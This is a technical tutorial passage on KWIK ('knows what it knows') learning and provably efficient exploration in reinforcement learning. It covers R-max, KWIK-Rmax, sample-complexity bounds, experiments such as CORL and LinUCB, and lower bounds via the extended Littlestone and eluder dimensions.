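Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") in 1998. It treats a state as known once the agent has visited it often enough to estimate what each action does there. When the agent is in a known state, E³ makes two plans using only the known part of the environment. One plan collects as much reward as possible within the known states, and the other tries to leave them quickly. The agent follows the first plan if it is good enough and the second otherwise. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.

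R-max needs only one plan for both exploring and earning reward. It keeps a count n(s, a) for each state-action pair. Until the count reaches a threshold m, the algorithm assumes that taking action a in state s earns the highest possible reward forever. After that, it uses the average reward and the observed frequencies of next states from the first m tries. The agent always takes the action that looks best under these assumptions. If an unknown pair looks worth a detour, the plan includes the detour, so the agent never has to decide explicitly whether to explore.

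In both algorithms, the count is a crude KWIK learner. It is the coin and dice learner from the previous section, with one die for each state–action pair, and it outputs ⊥ for the first m rolls of each die. Li, Littman and Walsh proposed keeping the rest of R-max and allowing any KWIK learner in place of the count.

### KWIK-Rmax step by step

The resulting algorithm, KWIK-Rmax, takes two KWIK learners as inputs, one to predict the probabilities of the next state and one to predict the reward. At every time step, the agent does the following.

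1. It queries both learners on every state–action pair.
2. Where both give a prediction, it copies the predictions into a model of the environment.
3. Where either answers ⊥, it enters a fictitious transition into the model: the action leads back to the same state with certainty and earns the maximum reward of 1.
4. It computes the best policy for this model, exactly or approximately.
5. It takes the action that this policy recommends in the current state and observes the reward and the next state.
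6. If the transition learner had answered ⊥ on the pair it just tried, it passes on the observed next state. It does the same with the reward for the reward learner.

The self-loop in step 3 gives an unknown pair a value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = V_max, and no real pair can be worth more. Suppose γ = 0.9, so V_max = 10, and the agent can earn 0.5 per step where it is, for a discounted total of 5. An unknown pair k steps away, with no reward on the way, appears to be worth 10 × 0.9^k, which is 5.3 for six steps and 4.8 for seven. So the agent leaves to investigate an unknown pair six steps away but not one seven steps away, because even the best possible outcome there would be worth less than staying. This optimism is dangerous where mistakes are irreversible, as a later section explains.

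Steps 1 and 2 show why the learner has to meet the KWIK standard. The agent plans using predictions for thousands of pairs, most of which it isn't about to try, so nothing will correct those predictions. They also have to be accurate for pairs unlike any the agent has tried. A KWIK guarantee covers them because it holds against an adversary who knows the true function. If the learner would give an inaccurate prediction on some pair, the adversary could present that pair next, and the guarantee limits the probability of this to δ. Only a ⊥ on a pair that the agent actually tries counts towards the KWIK bound, not one on a pair it only asks about in step 1.

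### Why the exploration ends

Theorem 3 of the 2011 KWIK article says that KWIK-Rmax is PAC-MDP whenever the transitions and rewards of a class of MDPs are KWIK-learnable. If the two learners have KWIK bounds B_T and B_R, the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε below optimal is of order

(1/(ε(1 − γ)²)) · [B_T(ε_T, δ) + B_R(ε_R, δ)] · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

Here the transition learner's required accuracy, ε_T, is proportional to ε(1 − γ)², and the reward learner's required accuracy, ε_R, is proportional to ε(1 − γ).

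The proof compares the real environment with an imaginary one that is identical on the known pairs and has the optimistic self-loops on the unknown ones. Three facts are enough:

- The best policy in the imaginary environment is worth at least V\*, since replacing real pairs with self-loops at maximum reward can only help.
- The agent's model is close to the imaginary environment, because the KWIK learners are accurate wherever they answer. The agent's policy is therefore worth nearly as much there as the agent expects.
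- The agent fares the same in the real environment as in the imaginary one until it tries an unknown pair.

So if the agent does worse than planned, it must be because it is likely to run into an unknown pair. Strehl and colleagues quantify this likelihood. Let H = (1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))), the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible. If the probability of trying an unknown pair within H steps is below ε/(2V_max), the agent's policy is within 4ε of optimal. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H is 46 steps and ε/(2V_max) is 0.005. The agent is therefore either within 0.4 of optimal, on a scale from 0 to 10, or has at least a 0.5% chance of learning something by trying an unknown pair in the next 46 steps.

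That chance can't last forever, because each time the agent tries an unknown pair, a learner that answered ⊥ gets an observation, and the KWIK bounds limit how often this can happen. An event with a 0.5% chance takes 200 attempts on average, and each attempt lasts 46 steps, so one ⊥ may come with about 9,200 suboptimal steps. Multiplying that by the total number of ⊥ answers gives the theorem's bound, apart from the factor ln(1/δ), which allows for bad luck.

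### What a longer horizon costs

For a finite MDP without further structure, the transition learner needs a die with S faces for each of the SA pairs. Its KWIK bound is of order S²A/ε_T², ignoring logarithms, which is S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). The theorem multiplies this by 1/(ε(1 − γ)²), so the total is of order

S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

which is also the bound that Strehl and colleagues prove for R-max. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes 1/(1 − γ) ten times larger and the bound a million times larger.

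The six powers of 1/(1 − γ) have separate causes. An error in the transition probabilities can lose the learner a share of V_max at every step, and these losses accumulate over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the learner needs ε_T proportional to ε(1 − γ)². Reaching that accuracy despite noise takes about 1/ε_T² observations, which accounts for four powers. Another comes from the horizon H, and the last from the small chance of running into something unknown. Part of the increase comes from a stricter target, because V_max rises from 10 to 100 and an ε of 0.1 therefore falls from 1% of the maximum to 0.1%. If ε stays at a fixed percentage of V_max, the bound grows by a factor of a thousand.

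An agent can also explore efficiently without learning a model. Delayed Q-learning, which Strehl and colleagues also analyse, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each state-action pair of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. All the estimates start too high, so the agent favours pairs it has rarely tried. Once the agent has tried a pair m times, the algorithm averages the m rewards plus the discounted estimates for the states that followed, and lowers Q(s, a) only if it exceeds that average by a clear margin. Each successful update therefore lowers an estimate by at least a fixed amount, and the estimates can't fall below zero, so the number of successful updates is limited.

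Delayed Q-learning's bound is of order SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). It is linear in the number of states because the algorithm never estimates the S²A transition probabilities, but it grows faster than the other bound as ε shrinks or γ approaches 1. Delayed Q-learning has the better guarantee when S exceeds 1/(ε(1 − γ)²), which is 1,000 states for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

### Which environments qualify

R-max learns about each state-action pair separately, so it is useless when there are too many states to visit. Theorem 3 applies to any environment whose transitions and rewards have KWIK learners, and the previous section's rules for combining learners produce many such learners. In the table, ε is the accuracy of the transition learner.

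| Class of MDP | What the transition learner has to find out | How it is built | What drives its KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | The probability of each next state for each state–action pair | A die for each pair, in an input partition | S²A/ε² |
| Linear dynamics | How each component of the next state depends linearly on features of the current state and action | A noisy linear regression for each component, in a cross product | The number of components and features, and 1/ε⁴ |
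| Typed offsets | The average shift, and its spread, for each action on each type of terrain | An estimate for each type–action pair, in an input partition | The number of types, actions and dimensions |
| Factored, known structure | The probability of each variable's next value, given the variables that influence it | Coins in an input partition, joined by a cross product | The number of variables, and 2^D if D on/off variables influence each one |
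| Factored, unknown structure | The same, and which variables influence which | A noisy union over the possible influences | In addition, the number of possible sets of D variables |

Factored structure greatly reduces how much the agent must learn. With 20 on/off variables there are 1,048,576 states, and a full transition table has about a trillion entries for each action. If three known variables influence each variable, the agent needs only 20 × 2³ = 160 coins per action. Even if it doesn't know which three, there are 1,140 possible sets for each variable and eight coins for each set, so it needs only 20 × 1,140 × 8 = 182,400 coins per action.

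The theorem counts steps in the environment, not computation. As written, KWIK-Rmax goes through every state to build its model. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a list of results in the field, notes that efficient exploration in factored MDPs still leaves a fundamentally hard planning problem.

The guarantees weaken quickly when the learner needs more data, as it does with linear dynamics. The KWIK bound for linear dynamics grows with 1/ε⁴. Replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)² and multiplying by 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) gives 1/(ε⁵(1 − γ)¹⁰), the rate that *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) also derives. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by ten billion.

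### Why a mistake-bound learner can't guide the agent

A reward that depends on a conjunction, such as "switch 3 is on and switch 8 is off", shows the difference between the two kinds of learner. Suppose an agent faces 20 switches. At each step it can flip one switch or leave them all alone, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the setting satisfies an unknown conjunction. A standard mistake-bound learner for conjunctions makes at most 21 mistakes. It starts with the strictest possible hypothesis, which no setting satisfies, and drops a condition only when a rewarded setting violates it.

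If this learner replaces the KWIK reward learner, it predicts a reward of 0 for every setting, so all policies look equally good and the agent has no reason to touch the switches. If the agent leaves them alone in an unrewarded setting, it receives the predicted reward of 0. The learner then never makes a mistake, let alone 21, so the agent never learns anything. A rewarded setting is at most 20 flips away, and with γ = 0.9, reaching it and staying there would be worth at least about 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.2, so the agent is suboptimal on every step.

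The learner could instead predict a reward wherever the data allow one. This would make the agent search, but if the conjunction involves all 20 switches, the task is the same as opening the 20-switch lock. The learner could then be wrong on every setting but one and would lose its small mistake bound. A KWIK learner may need as many ⊥ answers, but no agent can avoid a long search for a single rewarded setting among a million. The small mistake bound is misleading here because it applies to predictions on settings that somebody else chooses.

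### Tests on terrain and roads

In *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009) tested the typed-offset class with an R-max-style algorithm called CORL. It assumes that an action moves the agent by a fixed average amount plus Gaussian noise, and that both depend only on the action and the type of terrain. In one experiment, a LEGO robot had to cross an area of carpet and of rocks embedded in wax to reach a goal near the boundary. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right, and an overhead camera tracked its position. Its reward was +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for leaving the area and −0.01 for each action.

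A grid version of the task had 40 × 30 × 10 = 12,000 states, so R-max would have had to learn roughly 36,000 state–action pairs separately. CORL had only six type–action pairs to learn, and it treated each as known after four tries. Over three runs of about 25 episodes, it learned to earn near-optimal reward consistently. So did the comparison algorithm, RAM-Rmax, which also shares data within terrain types but works on the grid. CORL's computing time per episode stayed roughly constant, while RAM-Rmax's grew. The experiment shows that the simple model was good enough for real terrain, but it provides little evidence about the value of tracking ignorance, because both algorithms did that.

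Another test used GPS data from 27 cars around Boston to simulate a drive to work over three types of road. Brunskill and colleagues averaged the results over 20 rounds of 50 episodes. From the tenth episode on, CORL's average reward per episode was 0.27 with three road types and 0.00 when it treated all roads alike. Ordinary Q-learning, which took a random action 10% of the time, averaged −3.25 and needed about 500 episodes before it reached work consistently. CORL worked even though its Gaussian model only approximated the real speeds. But Q-learning had neither a model nor the road types, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of directed exploration from that of generalizing.

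In PuddleWorld, a standard simulated task, CORL averaged −19.9 over the first 50 episodes, against about −130 for an R-max variant that interpolates between nearby states. CORL again had an advantage, because it was given the reward function and the fact that each action works the same way everywhere.

These results don't test the guarantee. Brunskill and colleagues chose the thresholds by informal experimentation, and in the robot and driving tasks they set γ to 1, where the discounted bound doesn't apply. Their theorem requires a number of tries per type–action pair that grows as the number of pairs times N⁸/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴δ), where N is the number of state dimensions. With the robot's three dimensions and six pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁷ tries per pair even without the constant factors, while the robot managed with four. Brunskill and colleagues acknowledge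 that the bounds are too large for many practical uses.

### A test on news readers

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) ran a much larger test of a related method, choosing which article to feature on the Yahoo! front page. Each visit is a separate decision with an immediate reward, a click or no click, so there is no planning. The algorithm, LinUCB, predicts the probability of a click with a linear function of the user's features x, adds a bonus proportional to √(xᵀQx), and shows the article with the highest total. An article that has had few readers like the current one gets a larger bonus. Q is the same matrix that Walsh and colleagues use in their KWIK learner for linear regression, so LinUCB measures ignorance in the same way, but it never answers ⊥ because its bonus shrinks gradually instead of disappearing at a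 threshold.

The data came from visits in May 2009 for which Yahoo! had chosen the article at random. To test an algorithm, the team replayed the log and checked which article the algorithm would have shown. If its choice matched the logged article, the algorithm received the recorded click or non-click. Otherwise the team skipped the visit. Because the logged choices were random, the remaining visits are a fair sample of what the algorithm would have seen in live use. The team used one day of data, with 4.7 million events, for tuning and a week, with about 36 million, for evaluation.

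The main comparison was with ε-greedy, which shows a random article on a fraction ε of visits and the apparent best on the rest (this ε is unrelated to accuracy). The table gives click rates relative to random choice. "Learning" covers visits where the algorithm explored, and "deployment" covers visits where it showed the article with the best current estimate. "Separate" models learn each article's weights independently, and "shared" models also learn some weights common to all articles.

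| Algorithm | All data, deployment | All data, learning | 1% of data, deployment | 1% of data, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 | 1.139 |
| ε-greedy, separate | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 | 1.183 |
| LinUCB, separate | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 | 1.197 |
| ε-greedy, shared | 1.739 | 1.521 | 1.342 | 1.200 |
| LinUCB, shared | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 | 1.446 |

The paper's main result is a 12.5% increase in clicks, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of that comes from using features, since ε-greedy with the same features reaches 1.769. With plenty of data, the exploration method hardly matters in deployment, and ε-greedy is slightly ahead when weights are shared. LinUCB does better during learning, because it wastes fewer visits on articles already found to be unpopular, and in deployment when data are scarce. With shared weights and 1% of the data, it gets about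 10% more clicks than ε-greedy in deployment and 20% more while learning.

### From a switch to confidence intervals

Theoretical work also moved toward graded uncertainty, as in LinUCB. R-max waits until it has m samples of a state-action pair, then uses those and ignores any later ones. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) analysed a version of UCRL (Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning), which instead keeps a confidence interval for each transition probability. Among the MDPs consistent with these intervals, the agent picks the one that allows the most reward and follows its optimal policy. Its optimism about a pair decreases as the intervals shrink. The analysis replaces the division into known and unknown with a "knownness" index that rises in stages, and the required number of visits to a state depends on how often the current policy is likely to reach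 it.

The bound is also tighter because it uses a sharper inequality. Hoeffding's inequality gives every coin the same bound as a fair one, whereas Bernstein's uses the coin's variance, p(1 − p). Long-lasting effects, which make errors more harmful when γ is near 1, typically involve states that the agent rarely leaves. The transition probabilities from these states are close to 0 or 1, so their variance is small and the agent needs fewer visits to estimate them.

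If each action can lead to at most two next states, the number of suboptimal steps is of order SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), ignoring logarithms. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 4 × 10⁷, compared with 4 × 10¹³ for R-max. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies the first figure by a thousand and the R-max figure by a million. Without the restriction on next states, the bound gains roughly another factor of S, which Lattimore and Hutter thought was probably unnecessary. They also prove a lower bound for every algorithm that matches SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) up to logarithms. Later work can therefore close the gap for general finite MDPs but can't improve on that rate in the worst case.

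A PAC-MDP bound ignores losses smaller than ε, even if they go on forever, and counts a disastrous step the same as a slightly bad one. Regret, an alternative measure, adds up all the reward that an agent loses compared with an optimal policy. Another approach removes the need for exploration. *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a lecture by Jamieson for a University of Washington course, assumes a simulator that the learner can query directly about any state and action. The learner still needs to know how many samples to take, but not how to reach the states it is ignorant about.

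## How often a learner must say "I don't know"

The 20-switch lock is an example of a class called the singletons. For n-bit inputs there are 2^n singletons, one per input, and each gives "yes" on its own input and "no" on all the others. As with the lock, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most one mistake. If the learner must never be wrong, an adversary can force it to give 2^n − 1 answers of ⊥, which is more than a billion for 30 bits.

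Randomizing hardly helps. A learner with failure probability δ could answer "no" without evidence on a randomly chosen fraction δ of the inputs, but it would still have to answer ⊥ on the rest.

Conjunctions are just as hard. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes for n switches, as in the previous section. Now suppose the learner may not guess, but knows that the conjunction only requires switches to be on, never off. The adversary first shows the setting with every switch off, and the label is "no". This rules out only the conjunction that requires nothing. The adversary then shows the settings with one switch on, again labelled "no", and each rules out only the conjunction that requires exactly that switch. It continues with two switches on, then three, and so on, and each input rules out a single conjunction. After 2^n − 1 ⊥ answers, only the conjunction that requires all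 n switches is left. This argument raises the lower bound to 2^n − 1, from the order 2^(n/2) bound that Li and colleagues gave in 2008.

### Trading mistakes for fewer ⊥ answers

Sayedi and colleagues worked out how many ⊥ answers a learner can save if it may make up to k mistakes. In their model the learner sees the true label after every input, including those it answers. (With k = 0 this changes nothing, because a learner that answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree already knows what the label will be.)

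Their algorithm keeps a version space, as enumeration does, and takes a vote on each input. If the minority has fewer than s members, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise it answers ⊥.

Suppose the class has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. The algorithm sets s = √|H| = 1,024. The learner answers ⊥ only when both sides of the vote have at least 1,024 hypotheses. The label then eliminates one side, so this can happen at most 1,024 times. If the learner predicts a label and is wrong, the correct hypothesis is in the minority, which has at most 1,023 members. Enumeration can then identify it with at most 1,022 more ⊥ answers, which keeps the total below 2,048.

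For k mistakes, the threshold starts at s = |H|^(k/(k+1)), and after each mistake the learner recomputes it from the hypotheses and mistakes it has left. With k = 3 the threshold is 2¹⁵ at first, and at most 2¹⁰ and then 2⁵ after the first two mistakes. After the third, the learner has to enumerate. Each of these four stages allows at most 32 ⊥ answers, which makes 128. In general, the number of ⊥ answers is at most

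(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Smallest minority that triggers ⊥ at the start | Most ⊥ answers, for 2²⁰ hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 128 |
| 20 | never needed | 0 |

In the last row the learner simply follows the majority, so each mistake at least halves the version space and 20 mistakes are enough. (The printed pseudocode answers ⊥ only if the minority is *larger* than s. After the last permitted mistake s is 1, so that version could still bet against a minority of one and be wrong once too often.)

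These numbers are guarantees for any class of this size, but the algorithm can do much better. In the lock example, the minority always has one member, so a learner allowed one mistake guesses from the start and never answers ⊥.

Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to the well-known egg-dropping puzzle. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of an n-floor building from which an egg survives the fall. With a single egg, the only safe method is to go up floor by floor. With two eggs and 100 floors, the person can drop the first egg from every tenth floor and, when it breaks, use the second to check the floors in between, which takes at most 19 drops. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, since it narrows the answer down to a few floors. A drop that the egg survives rules out a few floors, as a ⊥ answer rules out a few hypotheses. A learner allowed k mistakes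 is like a person with k + 1 eggs, because the last egg must survive until the answer is certain.

The egg-dropper can do better by shortening the steps on the way up, climbing 14 floors first, then 13, then 12, and so on. This leaves fewer floors to check when the first egg breaks late, and the worst case falls from 19 drops to 14. In the same way, a learner that adjusts s after every input needs only about √(2|H|) ⊥ answers with one mistake, or 1,448 instead of 2,048.

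Like enumeration, this algorithm is impractical for large classes, but some classes allow shortcuts. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches and lights up when at least one switch from an unknown subset is on. The learner keeps a list of the switches it doesn't yet know to be in or out of that subset. If a switch known to matter is on, it answers "lit", and if all the switches that are on are known not to matter, it answers "dark". Otherwise, it counts the undetermined switches that are on. If there is only one, it answers ⊥, and the label shows whether that switch matters. If there are two or more, it guesses "lit", and if the lamp is dark, it learns that none of them matter. Each ⊥ therefore settles one switch and each mistake settles at least two, so the number of ⊥ answers plus twice the number of mistakes is at most 20. For example, a learner that makes five mistakes can give at most ten ⊥ answers.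 If no mistakes are allowed, this class can need 1,048,575 ⊥ answers, for the same reason as conjunctions.

A refined version also stores pairs of switches in which at least one matters. With 20 switches, it makes at most six mistakes but may answer ⊥ up to 30 times.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

A bound based on |H| is the same for all classes of the same size. In 2008, Li and colleagues posed the open problem of finding a "dimension" of a hypothesis class that would give its KWIK bound. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) solved it for yes-or-no classes without noise in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. They built on the Littlestone dimension, which is the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee never to exceed if it must always answer.

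In the cold-store alarm example, the thresholds 4, 5, 6 and 7 were still possible after two readings. If the learner must answer, an adversary would ask about 5 degrees, where two thresholds predict noise and two predict silence. Whatever the learner says, the adversary can reveal the opposite, which leaves two thresholds. It then asks about the one temperature on which those two disagree and causes a second mistake. Only one threshold now remains, so the adversary cannot force a third.

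This strategy forms a tree. Each branching point is an input with a branch for each label, and each path ends at a hypothesis that fits all the labels on it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree whose paths are all equally long, which is 2 here.

The same strategy would produce only two ⊥ answers against a learner that may not make mistakes. The adversary can get three by asking about 4 degrees first. Only threshold 4 predicts noise there, so silence would be a good guess, but the learner has to answer ⊥ because the guess could be wrong. The adversary reveals silence, which leaves three thresholds. It does the same at 5 degrees and again at 6.

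The extended Littlestone dimension covers both cases and everything in between. Let E(V, k) be the number of rounds on which an adversary can make the best deterministic learner either answer ⊥ or be wrong, if V is the version space and the learner may still make k mistakes. Let V(x, y) be the hypotheses in V that give the label y on input x, and let ȳ be the other label. For a finite class:

- E(V, k) = 0 if V has only one member.
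- E(V, 0) = 1 + the maximum of E(V(x, y), 0), over all inputs x on which V disagrees and both labels y.
- For k ≥ 1, E(V, k) = 1 + the maximum, over the same x and y, of the smaller of E(V(x, y), k) and E(V(x, ȳ), k − 1).

In the third line, y is the label that the adversary will reveal if the learner answers ⊥. The learner can answer ⊥ and keep all k of its allowed mistakes, or it can guess y, in which case the adversary reveals ȳ and the learner has one fewer mistake left. The learner picks the better option for itself, so the line takes the smaller of the two values. Guessing ȳ would only waste a mistake, because the adversary would still reveal y.

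For the four thresholds, the second line gives E = 3, which the adversary reaches by asking about 4, 5 and then 6 degrees. With one mistake allowed, the adversary has to go back to asking about 5 degrees. Either label leaves two thresholds, enough for one more round, so E = 2. Asking about 4 degrees would now help the learner, which would predict silence and, if wrong, would know the threshold.

For each of its three possible answers, the best learner computes the worst-case number of ⊥ answers that would result, and it picks the answer with the lowest number. When k = 0, this is the enumeration algorithm, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer ⊥ answers than enumeration on any noise-free yes-or-no class. Enumeration is therefore optimal even where it needs far fewer than |H| − 1 ⊥ answers, as in the bar with an instigator and a peacemaker, and in those cases the |H| − 1 bound is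 loose.

Zhang and Chaudhuri also sharpen the bound for finite classes. E(H, k) is at most the largest t for which

1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of t. The left side is the number of possible records of t egg drops with k + 1 eggs, if a record states which drops broke an egg. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* had suggested that the egg puzzle could yield a tighter bound than Sayedi and colleagues' formula. For 2²⁰ hypotheses, the new bound is 1,447 rounds with one mistake and 71 with three, and these figures include the mistakes. Threshold classes reach it exactly, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the class than its size.

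Allowing a few mistakes doesn't always help, though. Suppose an inspector checks an endless series of distinct parts, knowing only that at most three are faulty. An inspector who passes every part makes at most three mistakes, but one who must guarantee at most two may have to answer ⊥ without limit. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that this happens for any number l of possible exceptions in an infinite domain. The extended Littlestone dimension is l if the learner is allowed l or more mistakes, and infinite if it is allowed fewer. The large reductions in the table above depend on the class being finite.

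### The eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had introduced a closely related quantity, the eluder dimension, in 2013 to analyse how optimistic algorithms explore. The eluder dimension of a class is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no output is determined by the earlier ones. For yes-or-no functions, it is the largest m for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₘ and a true function f\* such that, for every i, some hypothesis agrees with f\* on x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ but disagrees with it on xᵢ.

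Unrolling the second line of the recurrence shows that the eluder dimension equals E(H, 0), the extended Littlestone dimension at zero mistakes. Each step adds 1 for an input on which hypotheses in the version space disagree, then keeps the hypotheses that give one of the two labels. E(H, 0) is therefore the length of the longest sequence of labelled inputs in which the hypotheses remaining at each step disagree about the next input. Some hypothesis f\* fits all the labels, and at each step the hypotheses on the other side of the disagreement match f\* on the earlier inputs and differ from it on the current one. The sequence therefore meets the definition of the eluder dimension. Conversely, the adversary can use any sequence that meets that definition. So in the noise-free yes-or-no case, the best possible KWIK bound for a deterministic learner is the eluder dimension.

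Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, shows that the eluder dimension of a class H of yes-or-no functions is at least log₂|H| and at most |H| − 1. The lower bound holds because an adversary can repeatedly pick an input on which hypotheses in the version space disagree and reveal the majority's label. At least half of the hypotheses survive each round, so this can go on for at least log₂|H| rounds. For a class of 2²⁰ functions, the best KWIK bound is therefore between 20 and 1,048,575.

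It also follows that no infinite class of yes-or-no functions has a finite KWIK bound. Hanneke proves the slightly stronger result that every such class has an infinite sequence of inputs on which the learner never stops saying "I don't know". The infinite classes from the section on algorithms, such as distances to an unknown point, have finite bounds because their outputs are real numbers. One exact distance can rule out every candidate point outside a circle, whereas a yes-or-no answer only splits the candidates into two groups.

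### What makes a class expensive

Two simpler quantities help explain where a class falls between these limits. Both compare hypotheses with a function f\*, which may be any function in the class. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for each input in the set, some hypothesis differs from f\* on that input and no other in the set. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each position, some hypothesis agrees with f\* on every input before that position and differs from it on every input from that position on.

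The eluder dimension is at least as large as either of them, since both are special kinds of eluder sequence. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove that it can't be large unless at least one of them grows too:

max(star, threshold) ≤ eluder ≤ 4^max(star, threshold).

The proof of the upper limit uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that any large enough structure must contain. In an eluder sequence, the i-th hypothesis has to match f\* on earlier inputs but may or may not match it on later ones. In the proof, a line joins each pair of inputs. The line is red if the earlier input's hypothesis matches f\* on the later input and blue if it doesn't. Any long enough sequence must contain a sizable group of inputs joined only by lines of the same colour. A red group is a star set and a blue one is a threshold sequence. Li, Foster and colleagues show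 that the exponential gap does occur, since for every N there is a class with eluder dimension N whose star number and threshold dimension are only of order log N.

The table below compares three classes with 2²⁰ functions each. One class is the parities on 20 switches, which are rules of the form "an odd number of the switches in this set are on", with one rule for each subset of the switches.

| Class | Littlestone dimension | Star number | Threshold dimension | Eluder dimension |
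|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons (the lock) | 1 | 1,048,575 | 2 | 1,048,575 |
| Thresholds | 20 | 2 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| Parities | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The lock requires many ⊥ answers because seeing what happens at one setting reveals almost nothing about the others. Thresholds also require many, because the adversary can avoid readings that would eliminate half of the thresholds and instead move the readings up one degree at a time. The adversary can't slow the learner this way with parities. They are linear functions in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so the learner can use the linear-independence test from the navigation example. Each ⊥ gives it a new independent equation, and 20 equations determine the answer on all 1,048,576 settings. It never has to be wrong, and it answers ⊥ no more times than the number of mistakes it would have to risk if it always answered.

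So a learner can avoid all mistakes while rarely saying "I don't know" only if a few observations settle everything else, whichever observations they are. A class can have a low mistake bound without meeting this condition, as in the lock example. The threshold dimension is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is, so if a class has a finite mistake bound but no finite KWIK bound, its star number must be infinite. The inspector's class is an example, because any part could be an exception regardless of the others. All these counts assume that an adversary picks every input, and a later section covers what changes when most inputs are random.

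### Real-valued outputs and noise

For real-valued functions, the definition needs a tolerance ε. A new input now counts if some hypothesis differs from f\* by more than ε there, even though its squared differences from f\* on the earlier inputs add up to at most ε². Linear functions of d variables with weight vectors of length at most R, on inputs of length at most 1, have an eluder dimension of order d log(R/ε), which is close to the d independent inputs of the exact case. But a small change to the functions can make the dimension much larger. If negative values of the linear function are replaced with zero, the result is a ReLU unit, a basic component of neural networks, and the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with d, as a later section discusses.

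Hanneke gives a general criterion to use instead of counting hypotheses. Up to a constant factor in ε, the eluder dimension is finite exactly when some finite list of functions approximates every function in the class to within ε on all inputs at once. Such a list exists for linear functions with bounded weights and inputs, though it may be very long.

The eluder dimension counts how many times an input can be new in a way that matters. It doesn't count the repeated observations a learner needs to average out noise. A coin of unknown bias has only one input, and its eluder dimension is 1 at a tolerance of 0.05, but the coin learner needs 1,060 ⊥ answers to estimate the bias to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

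## What happens when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class

Suppose a KWIK learner assumes that the output is proportional to the input, f(x) = θx, with an unknown weight θ and no noise, but the true function is min(x, 2), which equals x up to 2 and then stays flat, like a sensor that has reached the top of its range. The learner answers ⊥ on the input 1 and observes an output of 1. Only θ = 1 fits, so the learner has used up its KWIK bound of 1 and will answer every input from now on. If the next input is 1,000, it answers 1,000, although the correct output is 2. The protocol shows outputs only after a ⊥, so the learner never observes the error.

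### Undetermined and unfamiliar inputs

An input of 1,000 is far from the input of 1 that the learner has seen, and a person might hesitate for that reason alone. But the KWIK test only checks whether the remaining hypotheses disagree about the input, and here only one is left, so there is no disagreement. The agent in the navigation example benefited from the same feature, because it knew the cost of the bottom route without having tried it.

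An input can also be close to past observations and still be undetermined. If the cold-store learner has observed silence at 4 degrees and noise at 6, the threshold could be 5 or 6, so the learner has to answer ⊥ at 5 degrees.

For some learners the two properties are nearly the same. Memorization outputs ⊥ on exactly the inputs it hasn't seen, and a Gaussian process whose kernel relates only nearby inputs is uncertain far from its data. This is because their assumptions let the outputs at distant inputs vary freely. A learner with stronger assumptions can make more predictions far from its data, but their accuracy depends on those assumptions being right.

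*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two properties can differ. The target function is sin(x² + y²), which depends only on the distance r from the origin. The 1,200 training points had r between 1 and 2.2, and the test points had r between 2.2 and 4. A search over formulas recovered the exact function from the training data alone. The sine repeats whenever r² grows by 2π, so 56.3% of the test points are a whole number of periods from some point in the training range and have the same output as that point. For example, r = 2.83 matches r = 1.31. The point at r = 2.45 is closer to the training data but is not a whole number of periods from any point in the training range.

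A detector that abstains on inputs far from the training data abstained on both groups of test points. Its distance scores also ranked the groups in the wrong order, because the points with repeated outputs were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point and the others were 0.82 from it.

Which answers are determined here still depends on the hypothesis class. A learner that assumes only that the output is a function of r² with period 2π can't answer the other 43.7% of the test points, but one that assumes the truth is among the formulas in the search can answer every point once only one formula remains. The distance detector makes neither assumption, so neither can mislead it. It abstains needlessly on the sine, but it would have stopped the learner in the first example from answering 1,000.

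### Why the learner has to stop answering ⊥

KWIK learning requires accurate predictions only if the true function is in the hypothesis class, but it limits the number of ⊥ answers either way, at least in the formal definition of 2008. So if a learner has a KWIK bound of 50 and its first 50 ⊥ answers all bring outputs that don't fit any function in its class, it must still make a prediction for every later input, with no guarantee of accuracy.

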